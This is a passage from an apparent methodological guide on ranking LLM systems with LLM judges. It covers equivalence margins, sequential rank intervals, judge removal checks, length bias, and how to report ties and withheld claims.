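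Five regimes are too few for a strong guarantee of this kind. If a sixth regime is like the first five, it has a one-in-six chance of being the system's best and the same chance of being its worst. An interval that stretches from the lowest to the highest bound in the first five regimes could therefore miss the system's rank in the sixth a third of the time. Allowing another 5% for errors in the regime-level intervals lowers the guarantee to about 62%. The only way to guarantee more with this method is to report that the system could finish anywhere from first to last.

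### Failing to find a difference and showing equivalence

Chang and colleagues added DeepSeek V4 Pro as a fourth judge because removing one of the original judges had changed the order of the lower places. DeepSeek scored Qwen 0.04 points above Gemini, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.09. They conclude that the lower ranks are a tie-class, which is correct in the sense that the data don't support an order between the two systems. The systems may still differ in quality, and most of the interval is above zero, where Qwen scores higher.

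Showing that two systems are equivalent requires a margin, and the usual method is to run two one-sided tests. One tests whether Qwen's lead is smaller than the margin, and the other tests whether Gemini's lead is. If both succeed at the 5% level, the systems are equivalent within that margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

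The 95% interval of −0.01 to 0.09 implies a standard error of about 0.026, so the 90% interval runs from about 0.00 to 0.08. With a margin of 0.10, Qwen and Gemini are equivalent on DeepSeek's aggregate score. With a margin of 0.05, the result is inconclusive, because Qwen's true lead could be above or below 0.05. The smallest margin that would support equivalence is about 0.08. The test would provide very little evidence of equivalence if an evaluator chose 0.10 after seeing these intervals.

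The margin also separates results that a table of significant differences would group together. The following examples use 95% intervals, which make the equivalence test slightly stricter than it needs to be, and a margin of 0.10.

| Interval for the gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0.12 to 0.30 | One system is better by more than the margin |
| 0.03 to 0.20 | One system is better, perhaps by too little to matter |
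| 0.02 to 0.08 | One system is better, but by too little to matter |
| −0.01 to 0.09 | Equivalent within the margin, with no supported order |
| −0.10 to 0.28 | Inconclusive |

A ranking based only on significance would treat the last two rows as the same kind of tie. But a buyer can choose the cheaper system with little risk in the fourth row, while in the fifth the cheaper system might be much worse.

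Chang and colleagues also justify calling the systems tied by noting that the 0.04 gap is only 0.14 times the study's planned minimum detectable effect of 0.29. The minimum detectable effect is a poor substitute for a margin because it depends on the size of the study. With a quarter of the cases, it would have been twice as large, and the same gap would have looked even more like a tie. The interval is better evidence, and Chang and colleagues do say that their verdicts rest on observed intervals rather than the minimum detectable effect.

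Their rules did include a margin, set in advance for another purpose. The short, correct control rationales would count as scoring like ordinary ones if the two averages were within 0.3 points of each other. That margin would be far too wide for comparing systems, because the middle half of all the ordinary rationales fell within 0.28 points of each other, and almost any two competent systems would pass as equivalent.

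Neuhof and Benjamini tested whether one model's accuracy on MMLU exceeded another's by more than 2 percentage points, instead of whether it was higher at all. With this margin, rank intervals overlapped for all three kinds of unit, including single answers. The test is a good way to avoid ranking models on trivial differences. But a pair that fails it isn't necessarily equivalent, since the data may be too noisy to show a gap of 3 or 4 points. To call the models equivalent, an evaluator still needs the two one-sided tests.

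Equivalence within a margin isn't transitive. If three systems have gaps of 0.08 between neighbors and the margin is 0.10, each neighboring pair falls within the margin, but the outer two systems are 0.16 apart. An evaluator who calls a whole group equivalent has to test the highest-scoring system against the lowest-scoring one.

### Rankings that people check repeatedly

The methods so far assume that the evaluator fixes the number of cases in advance and calculates the intervals once. But people often watch a leaderboard while results come in, stop when the order looks clear, and add cases when two systems are close. Each look is another chance for a false difference to appear, and stopping when the order looks clear makes that difference more likely to end up in the published ranking.

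Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions. When they checked the results once, ordinary rank intervals set to a 5% error rate were wrong in 3.3% or 3.6% of runs, depending on the test. When they checked 200 times, at least one check gave a false result in 30% of runs with one test and 51% with the other. Their own method, which stays valid however often anyone checks, was wrong in 1.6% of runs.

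The method tests each claim that one system is better than another through an imaginary series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes part of it on every case. Suppose the cases are pass or fail and the gambler always stakes half. The money grows by half when only the first system passes, falls by half when only the second passes, and stays the same when both get the same result. If the first system isn't better, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. That limit covers the whole evaluation, so the gambler can check the total after every case. Eleven wins and two losses would bring the total to 1.5¹¹ × 0.5², or 21.6 units, which is enough to support the claim.

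Khosravi and Huo average the results of five gamblers who stake between 3% and 50%, because the best stake depends on the unknown gap. An evaluator who ranks several systems must also correct for testing many claims. The simplest correction multiplies the 20 units by the number of ordered pairs, so four systems would need 12 × 20, or 240 units. Khosravi and Huo's full method needs less evidence in some cases, because it tests complete orderings of the systems. It rules out an ordering when the gamblers betting against it have made enough money on average, and reports only what all the remaining orderings share.

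Stopping early can save a lot of work. In old results for 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the method needed only 6.2% of the full MMLU evaluation to identify the top three models, because most of the others scored far below them. Ranking models with similar scores took much longer. Halfway through the evaluation, the method had confirmed half of the true differences among the 20 best models on MMLU, but almost none on another benchmark, ARC-Challenge.

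The guarantee holds only if the evaluator fixes the list of systems in advance, so it doesn't cover a public leaderboard that adds new models every week. On a fixed benchmark, the cases must also come in a random order. For ValueBlindBench, the evaluator would shuffle the cycles from all five regimes together and rescale the scores from 1–5 to 0–1. The resulting ranks would apply to those 250 cycles, not to new market regimes.

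An evaluator who can commit to checking the results only once doesn't need the betting method. Ordinary intervals are simpler, and they confirm more differences if the planned check comes early.

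## Checking whether the order depends on the judges or on writing style

A system with a narrow rank interval would probably keep its place on new cases scored by the same judges. The order might still change if a different panel scored the systems, or if their explanations were written in a different style. An evaluator can test for part of this with existing scores.

### Removing one judge at a time

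Chang and colleagues recomputed their ranking three times, leaving out a different judge each time. They compared each result with the full panel's order using Spearman's rank correlation, which for four systems is

correlation = 1 − (sum of squared changes in position) ÷ 10

The correlation was 1.0 without Gemini, 1.0 without GPT-5.5 and 0.2 without Claude. The last figure was below the minimum of 0.9 they had set in advance, so they brought in DeepSeek V4 Pro, which could not separate Qwen from Gemini either.

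Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed first in every version, so only places two to four could change. Three systems have six possible orders.

| Change in places two to four | Number of orders | Sum of squared changes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Two neighbors swap | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| One system jumps over the other two | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Complete reversal | 1 | 8 | 0.2 |

Removing Claude therefore reversed the order of the lower three places. The table also shows that no value lies between 0.8 and 1.0, so any threshold above 0.8, including 0.9, requires an identical order.

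A small disagreement between judges was enough to reverse the order. GPT-5.5 and Qwen, at the two ends of the trio, were 0.027 points apart on the panel's average, so the gaps from the three judges added up to 0.081. If Claude's scores put them more than 0.081 apart in the same direction, the average of the other two judges reverses their order.

The two perfect correlations are weak evidence too. A random order would match the full panel's one time in six. A reduced panel is more likely to match, because both of its judges are also on the full panel. If the three judges' scores for the lower systems differed only by independent random error, a reduced panel would reproduce the full order slightly more than half the time, so two matches in three attempts is about what noise would produce.

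First place depends much less on the choice of judges. Each of the three judges gave Claude the highest average score, so averaging the scores from any group of them also puts it first. GPT-5.5 and Gemini placed Claude above their own entries, so self-preference can't explain Claude's lead.

A threshold of 0.9 is far easier to meet on a longer list. *AlienBench* (2026) ranks ten models by how far their descriptions of imaginary creatures depart from Earth animals. With ten systems, swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on would still leave a correlation of 0.94. *AlienBench* compared each judge's ranking with that of the other two judges, so no judge's scores counted on both sides, and found correlations of 0.89, 0.94 and 0.99. According to its main text, all three judges met the threshold, but its appendix correctly lists Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.89, as missing it. An evaluator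 with a short list would do better to drop the correlation and state which places in the ranking must stay the same after every removal.

No version of this check can detect an interpretation that all the judges share. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, alpha for the panel of models stayed between 0.73 and 0.80 whichever model the researchers removed. They then tried 26 judges, and none reproduced one human examiner's interpretation of the point that the regulations leave open.

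### One judge against the panel

The three judges in ValueBlindBench each put the lower systems in a different order, and correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. The judges also disagreed about the 36 planned comparisons, 20 of which were significant on the panel's scores.

| Judge used alone | Significant comparisons | Shared with the panel | Not found by the panel | Panel findings missed |
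|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 27 | 18 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini | 19 | 12 | 7 | 8 |

A significance test shows only that a gap would probably recur on new cases with the same scorer. Counting significant results as discoveries would favor choosing Claude and save most of the judging budget, but a judge's consistent bias can also produce significant results. Suppose one judge likes rationales full of figures and for that reason gives one system 0.30 points more than another, with a standard error of 0.08, which makes the gap highly significant. If the other two judges see no difference, the panel's average gap is 0.10, which probably isn't significant.

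The panel's 20 findings can also be wrong, because averaging sometimes hides a real difference that only one judge detects. The counts don't show whether the panel or the single judge was right, but an evaluator who used the panel instead of a single judge would have lost between five and nine of that judge's findings, depending on the judge.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models judge one another's answers to MT-Bench. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. In repeated trials with one judge drawn at random, the winner differed from the five-judge panel's winner 51% of the time. The panel's top three averaged 8.75, 8.72 and 8.61 out of 10, so the choice of judge mostly decided between models with nearly equal scores. On MindEval, a test of mental-health conversations where the leader was about half a point ahead on a five-point scale, the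 winner differed 20% of the time.

Rotating the five judges from one answer to the next lowered the rate on MT-Bench from 51% to 20% with the same number of calls. Adding more questions would not have fixed the problem. Zhu and colleagues point out that any bias all five judges share remains in the average.

Judges also disagree on other benchmarks. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude Sonnet models ranked roughly 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts. Truncated answers may have affected the result.

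Some evaluations need only one judge. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six inexpensive judges grade answers to 24 exam questions. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. On 12 of the questions, removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference, while removing both lowered reliability from 0.888 to 0.628. A trading rationale has no official answer, so Lin's result gives little support for judging one with a single model.

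### When judge scores can recover the true order

Even with unlimited cases, an evaluator may not be able to tell which system is better, because they don't know what mistakes the judge makes. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) works out when this matters.

Take a judge that can only pass or fail an output. Suppose it passes 80% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones. If a share p of a system's outputs is good, then

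pass rate = 0.30 + 0.50p

If a judge passes good outputs more often than bad ones and has the same error rates for every system, the system with more good outputs gets the higher pass rate. This means that even a fairly inaccurate judge can rank the systems correctly, and its error rates don't need to be known. If judges may treat their own outputs differently, two judges and four systems are enough to recover the order.

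With three or more levels, the guarantee no longer holds. In this invented example, a judge scores 100 outputs from each of two systems, Hazel and Rowan, on a scale of 1 to 3.

| | Recorded scores (1 / 2 / 3) | Average if the judge is accurate | Deserved scores if the judge gives a 1 to a quarter of outputs that deserve a 2 | Average if so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel | 20 / 60 / 20 | 2.00 | 0 / 80 / 20 | 2.20 |
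| Rowan | 33 / 30 / 37 | 2.04 | 23 / 40 / 37 | 2.14 |

An accurate judge and one that is harsh on middling work would leave the same recorded scores, but Rowan is better if the judge is accurate, and Hazel is better if the judge is harsh, since Hazel produces more middling work. Neither judge shows favoritism, because each treats the two systems identically. Vossler and colleagues prove that such pairs of systems can exist on any scale with three or more levels, however many judges score them.

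Some five-point rankings are still reliable despite the proof. A system that gets mostly 5s is better than one that gets mostly 2s under any sensible judge. Rankings are least reliable for systems with nearly equal averages, such as the lower three in ValueBlindBench. Pass-or-fail scoring also has drawbacks, since it discards differences among passing outputs and ranks systems by how often they pass, which may not be what readers care about.

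Vossler and colleagues suggest recomputing a ranking under a range of assumptions about how much the judge's mistakes vary between systems. On three of five benchmarks the order hardly changed, with correlations above 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, which contains olympiad-level problems, and to 0.77 on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. Answers on MMLU-Pro are either right or wrong, so two-level scoring offers limited protection when a judge's mistakes may differ between systems.

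Allowing for unknown judge errors also made rank intervals wider and more likely to contain a model's true rank. On MMLU-Pro, bootstrap intervals labelled 95% contained the true rank for only 47% of models, while the new intervals contained it for all of them. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the figures were 56% and 89%. The researchers deliberately used two weak judges, so the gap might be smaller with better ones.

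### Experts and a judge pick different winners

Real judges make different mistakes for different systems. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 attempts by four web agents, which are AI systems that operate a browser. Experts labelled each attempt a success or a failure, and the researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of 12 LLM judges. The experts agreed with at most about 70% of any judge's success verdicts.

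In Huang's comparison on the same data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first under the experts' labels, but GPT-4o ranked first when GPT-4o mini was the judge. The judge passed 18.0% of the attempts that experts had failed. If its error rates had been the same for every agent, the ranking should have stayed the same, apart from sampling noise. Its errors must have helped GPT-4o more than Claude, whether because the judge was biased toward its own model family or by chance on these attempts.

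The experts' labels put Claude only slightly ahead of GPT-4o, though, with success rates of 30.0% and 27.6% when three benchmarks are weighted equally. Of the six pairs, this was the only one whose order the judge reversed. A second expert relabelled some of the attempts and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them, so a few contestable labels could account for a gap of that size.

Replacing the judge with a program would not have guaranteed the right order. The benchmarks' own rule-based checker missed 42.3% of the successes and also reversed the order of one pair.

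Huang then used the expert labels to correct the judge's success rates, which brought the overall average to 27.8%, the same as the experts' average. But a correction based only on the judge's verdict and the benchmark treats every agent alike, so it can't remove leniency toward one of them. An evaluator needs expert labels on some outputs from each system being compared to detect that leniency.

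### Giving reliable judges more weight

Simple averaging gives a judge that picks almost at random as much influence as one that distinguishes outputs well. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate each judge's weight from the same comparisons that produce the ranking, without any human labels. In their model,

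probability that a judge prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−weight × (quality of A − quality of B)))

If A is ahead by 0.5, a judge with a weight of 3.5 picks A 85% of the time, and a judge with a weight of 0.05 picks A 51% of the time. These weights are close to the highest and lowest in one pool of eight judges that the researchers tested.

Adding data can do harm if the method ignores such differences. In simulations, the unweighted method's confidence intervals shrank around a biased estimate as comparisons accumulated, so they contained the true scores less often. On data from Chatbot Arena, weighting raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third to first, which Xu and colleagues describe as a correction. But GPT-4's weighted score was 0.728 and Claude-v1's was 0.725, each with an interval more than 0.4 wide, so calling them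 tied would be fairer.

In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) applies the idea to ratings and reports that it improves most on an older method when an evaluation has only a few hundred items. *Who can we trust?* (2026) found that one reliability figure per judge is often enough to cover all the qualities in a rubric. ValueBlindBench may be an exception, because agreement among its judges was 0.94 on action coherence but only 0.20 on constraint awareness.

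A high weight means that a judge agrees strongly with the pool's overall ranking, not that the judge is right. If most of the pool favors long answers, the method will give high weights to the judges that favor them most consistently. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that their model assumes judges' errors are independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families does not by itself make those errors independent.

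Weighting the judges differently would not have settled second place in the trading study. GPT-5.5 and Qwen swap places when Claude's weight goes from an equal share to zero. They tie at some weight in between, so whoever set the weights would be choosing which model came second.

### Short and correct, long and wrong

The checks on the panel cannot detect a stylistic preference that every judge shares. To look for one, Chang and colleagues planted their two sets of control rationales and decided beforehand how to interpret the scores. The long, confident, wrong rationales should score in the bottom quarter of the range for ordinary ones. If the short, correct rationales averaged more than 0.5 points below ordinary ones, that would indicate a bias toward wordiness.

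| Rationales | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.35 |
| Short and correct | 1.54 |
| Long, confident and wrong | 1.44 |

The long, wrong rationales scored as badly as they should have, so length and confidence alone did not earn high scores. But the short, correct ones scored 2.81 points below ordinary rationales (95% interval 2.77 to 2.85) and only 0.10 above the long, wrong ones. Removing the judge from the same model family as the controls changed neither result, so the problem doesn't come from one judge favoring its own family's style.

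Among ordinary rationales, length and score were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.077. To reconcile the two findings, Chang and colleagues propose that scores drop sharply for rationales under about 60 tokens and that length makes no difference above that. They add that this affects Gemini in particular, because 211 of its 250 ordinary rationales (84.4%) were that short. Only 7 of GPT-5.5's were, and none of Claude's or Qwen's.

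The study's own numbers rule this explanation out. Suppose Gemini's short rationales had scored 1.54, like the controls, and all its others had scored a perfect 5. Its average would have been

0.844 × 1.54 + 0.156 × 5 = 2.08

Yet Gemini finished within 0.02 points of both GPT-5.5 and Qwen. The four systems together averaged 4.35 and Claude could not have averaged more than 5, so each of the other three must have averaged at least 4.1. For Gemini to average 4.1, its short rationales must have averaged more than 3.9, so being under 60 tokens can't have lowered their scores by anything close to 2.81 points.

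Something else about the controls must account for most of the penalty. Their specification also ruled out hedging, although the rubric includes uncertainty handling. It required at least three features of the market data but nothing about position size or the portfolio's limits, so a control could meet the specification and still give judges nothing to credit on several dimensions. Gemini may have covered more of the rubric in its 60 tokens. The controls may also have been much shorter than Gemini's rationales, since 60 tokens was only their upper limit.

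Lin's study of exam grading gives some support to the idea that judges reward answers for covering more criteria. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with typical correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But Claude Sonnet 5 wrote answers 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's and earned almost the same average, 0.875 of full marks against 0.868. Lin concludes that judges rewarded the criteria an answer covered, and that fuller answers to a question are usually longer. These judges had official answers for most questions, so judges without them may behave differently.

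The controls still show that the trading rubric can score a sound decision with a brief explanation almost as low as a wrong one, which is a serious weakness. But they don't show that Gemini would have placed higher by writing more.

A much smaller effect of length could still reorder systems 0.027 points apart, and other evaluations have found length effects. On medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) associates a doubling of length with 0.59 more rubric points and a gain of 1.31 places, though the longer answers may have been better. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, partly avoids that problem by looking at pairs that people had called a tie. When the judge picked a winner in these pairs, it picked the longer response 68.7% of the time.

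Chang and colleagues could look for such an effect in their existing data by comparing Gemini's 211 short rationales with its 39 longer ones. A better experiment would vary length and correctness separately. Their controls vary the two together, so the study has no short, wrong rationales and no long, correct ones written to the same specification. With all four combinations, an evaluator could measure how much correctness affects scores at each length and how much length affects them when the facts stay the same.

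Some evaluators adjust scores for length instead. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had two models interpret the same medical reports concisely, normally and in detail to see how scores changed with length. It reports length-adjusted scores beside the originals. Reporting both is sensible because the adjustment can also remove credit that a longer answer earned by covering more.

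## Reporting ties, unreliable dimensions and withheld claims

In a single ranking, the evidence may support the first place but not the lower ones, and judges may disagree about what one dimension means. An evaluator therefore has to decide claim by claim what to publish. Chang and colleagues do this with a five-field verdict.

| Field | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Scope | Overall ranking, ranking on one dimension, comparison of two systems, or result on the adversarial controls |
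| Agreement | Publish, methodology finding or halt, depending on the agreement gates |
| Stability | Stable if the claim survives the removal of each judge, tie-class if it doesn't and an outside judge finds no clear order either, judge-dependent if the failure remains unexplained |
| Adversarial status | Passed, construct-sensitive, contaminated or not tested |
| Permitted level | Headline, qualified or no claim |

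The claim that Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first overall is stable, because the judges agreed closely enough on the aggregate score to pass the gate for publication and Claude stayed first whichever judge the researchers removed. But the judges gave short, correct rationales very low scores, which suggests that they rewarded something besides sound reasoning. Chang and colleagues therefore mark the claim construct-sensitive, which lowers its permitted level from headline to qualified.

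The results support the claim that Claude leads on the rationales the systems actually wrote, under a rubric that rewards coverage as well as substance. They don't show that Claude is the best investor, that it would lead regardless of rationale length, or that the rubric would score a terse but sound system fairly.

The claim that Qwen3-235B ranks above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is scoped as a comparison of two systems. The agreement field is again "publish", because it uses the panel's agreement on the aggregate score. Stability is "tie-class", because removing Claude as a judge changed the lower places and the outside judge couldn't separate the two systems. The adversarial status is "construct-sensitive", and the permitted level is "no claim".

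That result is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the published rules. Under those rules, "no claim" is only for a halt, a judge-dependent order or contamination of the same claim, and "qualified" is for a construct-sensitive claim. The rules don't mention tie-classes, so a literal reading would permit a qualified claim that Qwen beats Gemini. Anyone who borrows the scheme should add that members of a tie-class can't be ranked against each other. The rules also don't give a level for claims that nobody has tested with adversarial controls, but "qualified" seems reasonable for them.

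### Labels for pairs of systems

Huang's study of agent leaderboards gives each pair of systems one of five labels. The evaluator first states a target, meaning the mix of tasks that the claim is about, then works down this list and reports the first label that applies:

1. Unsupported: at least one system has no results on part of the target. Llama 3.3 had no runs on one of the four groups of web tasks in AgentRewardBench, so no ranking of all four agents could cover the whole set.
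2. Verifier-sensitive: expert labels and an automatic judge support different winners.
3. Underpowered: the interval around the gap includes zero, or the gap is smaller than the margin.
4. Target-sensitive: moving from the published mix of tasks to the target reverses the winner, or changes the gap by clearly more than the margin.
5. Stable: none of the above.

Huang tested the labels on simulated data with known answers, running each of five situations 300 times. The procedure chose the right label in 95.7% to 100% of runs. The simulated cases were fairly clear-cut, so real ones will probably be harder.

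The study also calculates how much the mix of tasks would have to change to erase a lead. In the earlier example, a trading system had leads of 0.25, 0.20, 0.10, 0.00 and −0.05 points in five equally weighted market regimes. Erasing its average lead would require moving 36% of the total weight from the two regimes where it leads most to the one where it trails. A reader who expects next year's markets to look mostly like the fifth regime should ignore the lead, and others can decide whether a shift that large is plausible.

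The two schemes detect different faults.

| Fault | Five-field verdict | Ordered labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judges disagree about a dimension | Agreement | No label |
| Removing one judge changes the order | Stability | No label |
| Judges reward style | Adversarial status | Only if expert labels reveal it |
| Systems attempted different tasks | No field | Unsupported |
| The gap is within sampling noise | No field | Underpowered |
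| The gap is too small to matter | No field | Underpowered |
| The order depends on the mix of tasks | No field | Target-sensitive |

The five-field verdict has no field for sampling noise, which is a serious omission. Two systems 0.009 points apart could keep their order by luck no matter which judge the evaluator removed. If the controls also passed, the rules would allow a headline about that difference. Chang and colleagues ran significance tests, but the verdict does not record the results.

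Huang's ordered labels have the opposite weakness, because a comparison can count as stable even when the judges barely agree on the dimension. Three comparisons on constraint awareness in ValueBlindBench could qualify, because they were statistically significant and the study had no expert labels to contradict them. An evaluator who uses judges should record both sets of checks, and should also split "underpowered" results into those that are inconclusive and those where the gap was shown to be smaller than the margin.

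### A one-page report

This model report covers the invented travel assistants Alder, Birch and Cedar, whose judges interpreted constraint awareness differently. The scores are the same as before, and the intervals are based on an assumed standard deviation of 0.6 points across trips for the gap between two systems.

| System | Clarity | Constraint awareness (not ranked) | Aggregate | Rank interval | Tie-class |
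|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4.80 | 4.30 | 4.55 | 1 | None |
| Birch | 4.10 | 3.80 | 3.95 | 2 to 3 | With Cedar |
| Cedar | 4.07 | 3.80 | 3.93 | 2 to 3 | With Birch |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rubric | Version 1.0, fixed before scoring |
| Clarity, anchor for a 5 | "Lists transport, lodging and activities for every day, in order" |
| Constraint awareness, anchor for a 5 | "Shows excellent awareness of the traveller's constraints" |
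| Agreement (weighted kappa, 95% interval) | Clarity 0.71 (0.64 to 0.77), constraint awareness 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26); minimum for a ranking 0.40 |
| Judges | Three models from three developers, none of them ranked; versions, settings and full prompt attached |
| Weights | 50% each; on clarity alone, Alder leads by 0.70 |
| Cases | The same 100 trips for every system, 900 judge calls |
| Margin | 0.10 points |
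| Smallest gap the study would usually detect | 0.17 points |
| Gaps (95% interval) | Alder over Birch 0.60 (0.48 to 0.72), Alder over Cedar 0.62 (0.50 to 0.74), Birch over Cedar 0.02 (−0.10 to 0.14) |
| Removing each judge in turn | Alder stays first by at least 0.37; Birch is second once, Cedar is second once, and they tie once |
| Human check of judge scores | None |
| Controls for writing style | None |

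| Claim withheld | Reason |
|---|---|
| Birch is second | The interval for its lead includes zero, and removing one judge puts Cedar ahead |
| Birch and Cedar are practically equal | The 90% interval extends to 0.12, beyond the margin |
| Any ranking on constraint awareness | Agreement is below the minimum, and the judges' written reasons show two readings of the anchor |
| Alder would lead whatever its writing style | Nobody tested this |
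| Alder plans better trips | No traveller or expert has checked the scores |

A full report would print the anchor for every score, not just for a 5. The clarity-only entry matters because half of the aggregate score comes from a dimension that failed its check. If Alder's lead had disappeared without that dimension, the evaluator should also have withheld the claim that Alder ranked first.

The list of withheld claims also guards against abuse, because a company whose product did badly on one dimension might welcome that dimension's removal as "unreliable". Printing the scores, the anchor and the reason for withholding the claim lets readers see what is missing and ask for a better test.

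The same discipline applies to single sentences. A company might summarize ValueBlindBench like this:

> Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the best AI investor, and Qwen3-235B edges out Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

The evidence supports this instead:

Three LLM judges scored systems' written reasons for cryptocurrency trades, across 250 decisions per system, and gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest average. The scores don't establish an order among GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Qwen3-235B. The judges gave very low scores to short, correct reasons. The study did not measure investment returns.

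The new version is three times as long, which is a drawback in a headline. If there's only room for one sentence, the first would work on its own because it contains no claims about the other three places or investing.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance recommends many of these entries but has little on ties. NAAIMES is a network of AI evaluation bodies from nine countries and the EU. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of scoring levels, each with explicit criteria, which an anchor such as "shows excellent awareness" would hardly provide.

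Under NAAIMES, evaluators should also compare an LLM judge's scores with human judgments on a representative sample, so the "none" in the model report would not meet this guideline. Several judges and a measure of agreement are optional. Evaluators should report standard errors or intervals, label versions and provide complete logs of the judges' work. But NAAIMES does not cover how to interpret results, so it has no rules for tie-classes, rank intervals or withheld claims.

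*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators disclose the judge's prompt and model version, the extent to which people audited its scores, and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals in almost every evaluation. In its example, two models answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly, but their intervals overlap, so there may be no statistical reason to prefer either.

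That caution is right with 100 questions. Even if the second model correctly answered every question the first did, plus four more, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.125. But one model can clearly lead another even when their intervals overlap, as Elm led Fir, so a report should give an interval for the gap itself, as the model report does.

NIST, the US standards agency, also has draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced it in January 2026 and describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft's reporting section covers statistical uncertainty, sharing of details and data, and qualified claims. The comment urges NIST to add variation between repeated runs and the severity of failures. Both additions concern the reliability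 of the AI system, but judges can give inconsistent scores even to a perfectly consistent system.

ISED recommends keeping some test cases private, because developers may train models on public ones. Publishing the anchors carries a similar risk, since systems can learn to write whatever earns a 5. But readers need the anchors to understand the scores, so an evaluator can publish them and keep enough cases private to check whether high scores carry over to cases developers haven't seen.

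### What to fix before scoring

Preregistration stops an evaluator from choosing rules to suit the scores. NAAIMES describes it as documenting and approving the experiments, along with draft reports of results, before work starts on the model to be tested. An evaluator could do this by filling in the model report with everything except the results and publishing a dated copy. The copy should fix:

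- the anchors, judges, prompts and weights
- the number of cases, and when scoring will stop
- the unit of analysis, the statistical test and the list of comparisons
- the margin and the minimum agreement
- what happens if a check fails, such as adding an outside judge

Anchors need to be tested on real outputs before the final scoring. NAAIMES suggests using two to five items for early exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation, with no overlap. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb, but they would work badly for a close ranking. If ValueBlindBench had kept only 20% to 30% of its 250 cycles per system for the final scores, the smallest gap it could usually detect would have risen from about 0.07 points to between 0.13 and 0.16 (assuming the standard deviation of 0.4 estimated earlier). Testing the anchors on a few dozen extra outputs would use much less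 data than setting aside 70% to 80% of the cycles.

Neuhof and Benjamini allow evaluators to choose the margin from the scores instead of from experience, if they choose it on one part of the data and test the systems on another.

After scoring, an evaluator can explore the data, for example by trying stricter agreement gates as Chang and colleagues did, as long as the report labels the results as exploratory. The evaluator can also rewrite an anchor after reading the judges' disagreements, but every system then needs new scores under the revised rubric before they appear in the same table. An explanation found in the data, such as a length below which scores collapse, needs to be tested on new cases before it can support a claim.

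### Objections to withholding ranks

Even weak evidence is useful to a reader who has to buy one system from a tie-class. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored Qwen slightly higher than Gemini. A reader with no earlier reason to favor either could estimate from those scores that Qwen has about a 94% chance of really scoring higher with that judge. If the two cost the same, choosing Qwen is reasonable. This is a good reason to publish scores and intervals, but not to rank the systems "second" and "third", because other judges order them differently.

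More often the tied systems differ in price or speed, and the reader can choose on that basis. Huang gives an example from tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in which all six pairwise comparisons of four agents were underpowered. If a reader subtracts a cost penalty from each agent's success rate, the preferred agent changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o4-mini once the penalty reaches about 5 percentage points per dollar spent on each attempt. The evaluator can't choose the right penalty for every reader, but can publish the costs.

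A small study can also make a real difference look like a tie. Suppose a company's product is truly 0.2 points worse than a rival's, and the gap varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.4. With 10 cases, the company would fail to find a significant difference about 70% of the time, and could announce that the products were "statistically tied". With 250 cases, it would almost always find the difference. The confidence interval from 10 cases would extend nearly 0.3 points either side of the observed gap, so readers could see that the study was too small to establish a tie. Evaluators should therefore print the interval beside every tie.

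The minimum agreement of 0.4 is a convention, and agreement of 0.39 is not meaningfully worse. But evaluators need some threshold for what to include in the headline results, and setting it before seeing the results stops them from moving it to keep one they like. In ValueBlindBench, the exact choice mattered little because the same five dimensions would have passed with any minimum from 0.21 to 0.60. If the report includes the agreement figures, readers can apply a stricter minimum themselves.

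Cost is the hardest objection for a small team. Chang and colleagues made 5,500 judge calls where a single judge would have needed 1,100, and argue that the extra cost is small compared with that of acting on a wrong ranking. That may be true for a trading system, but much less so for a recipe chatbot. Claude's repeated scores barely differed, so using one call per judge would have cut the total to 3,300 and changed the results very little.

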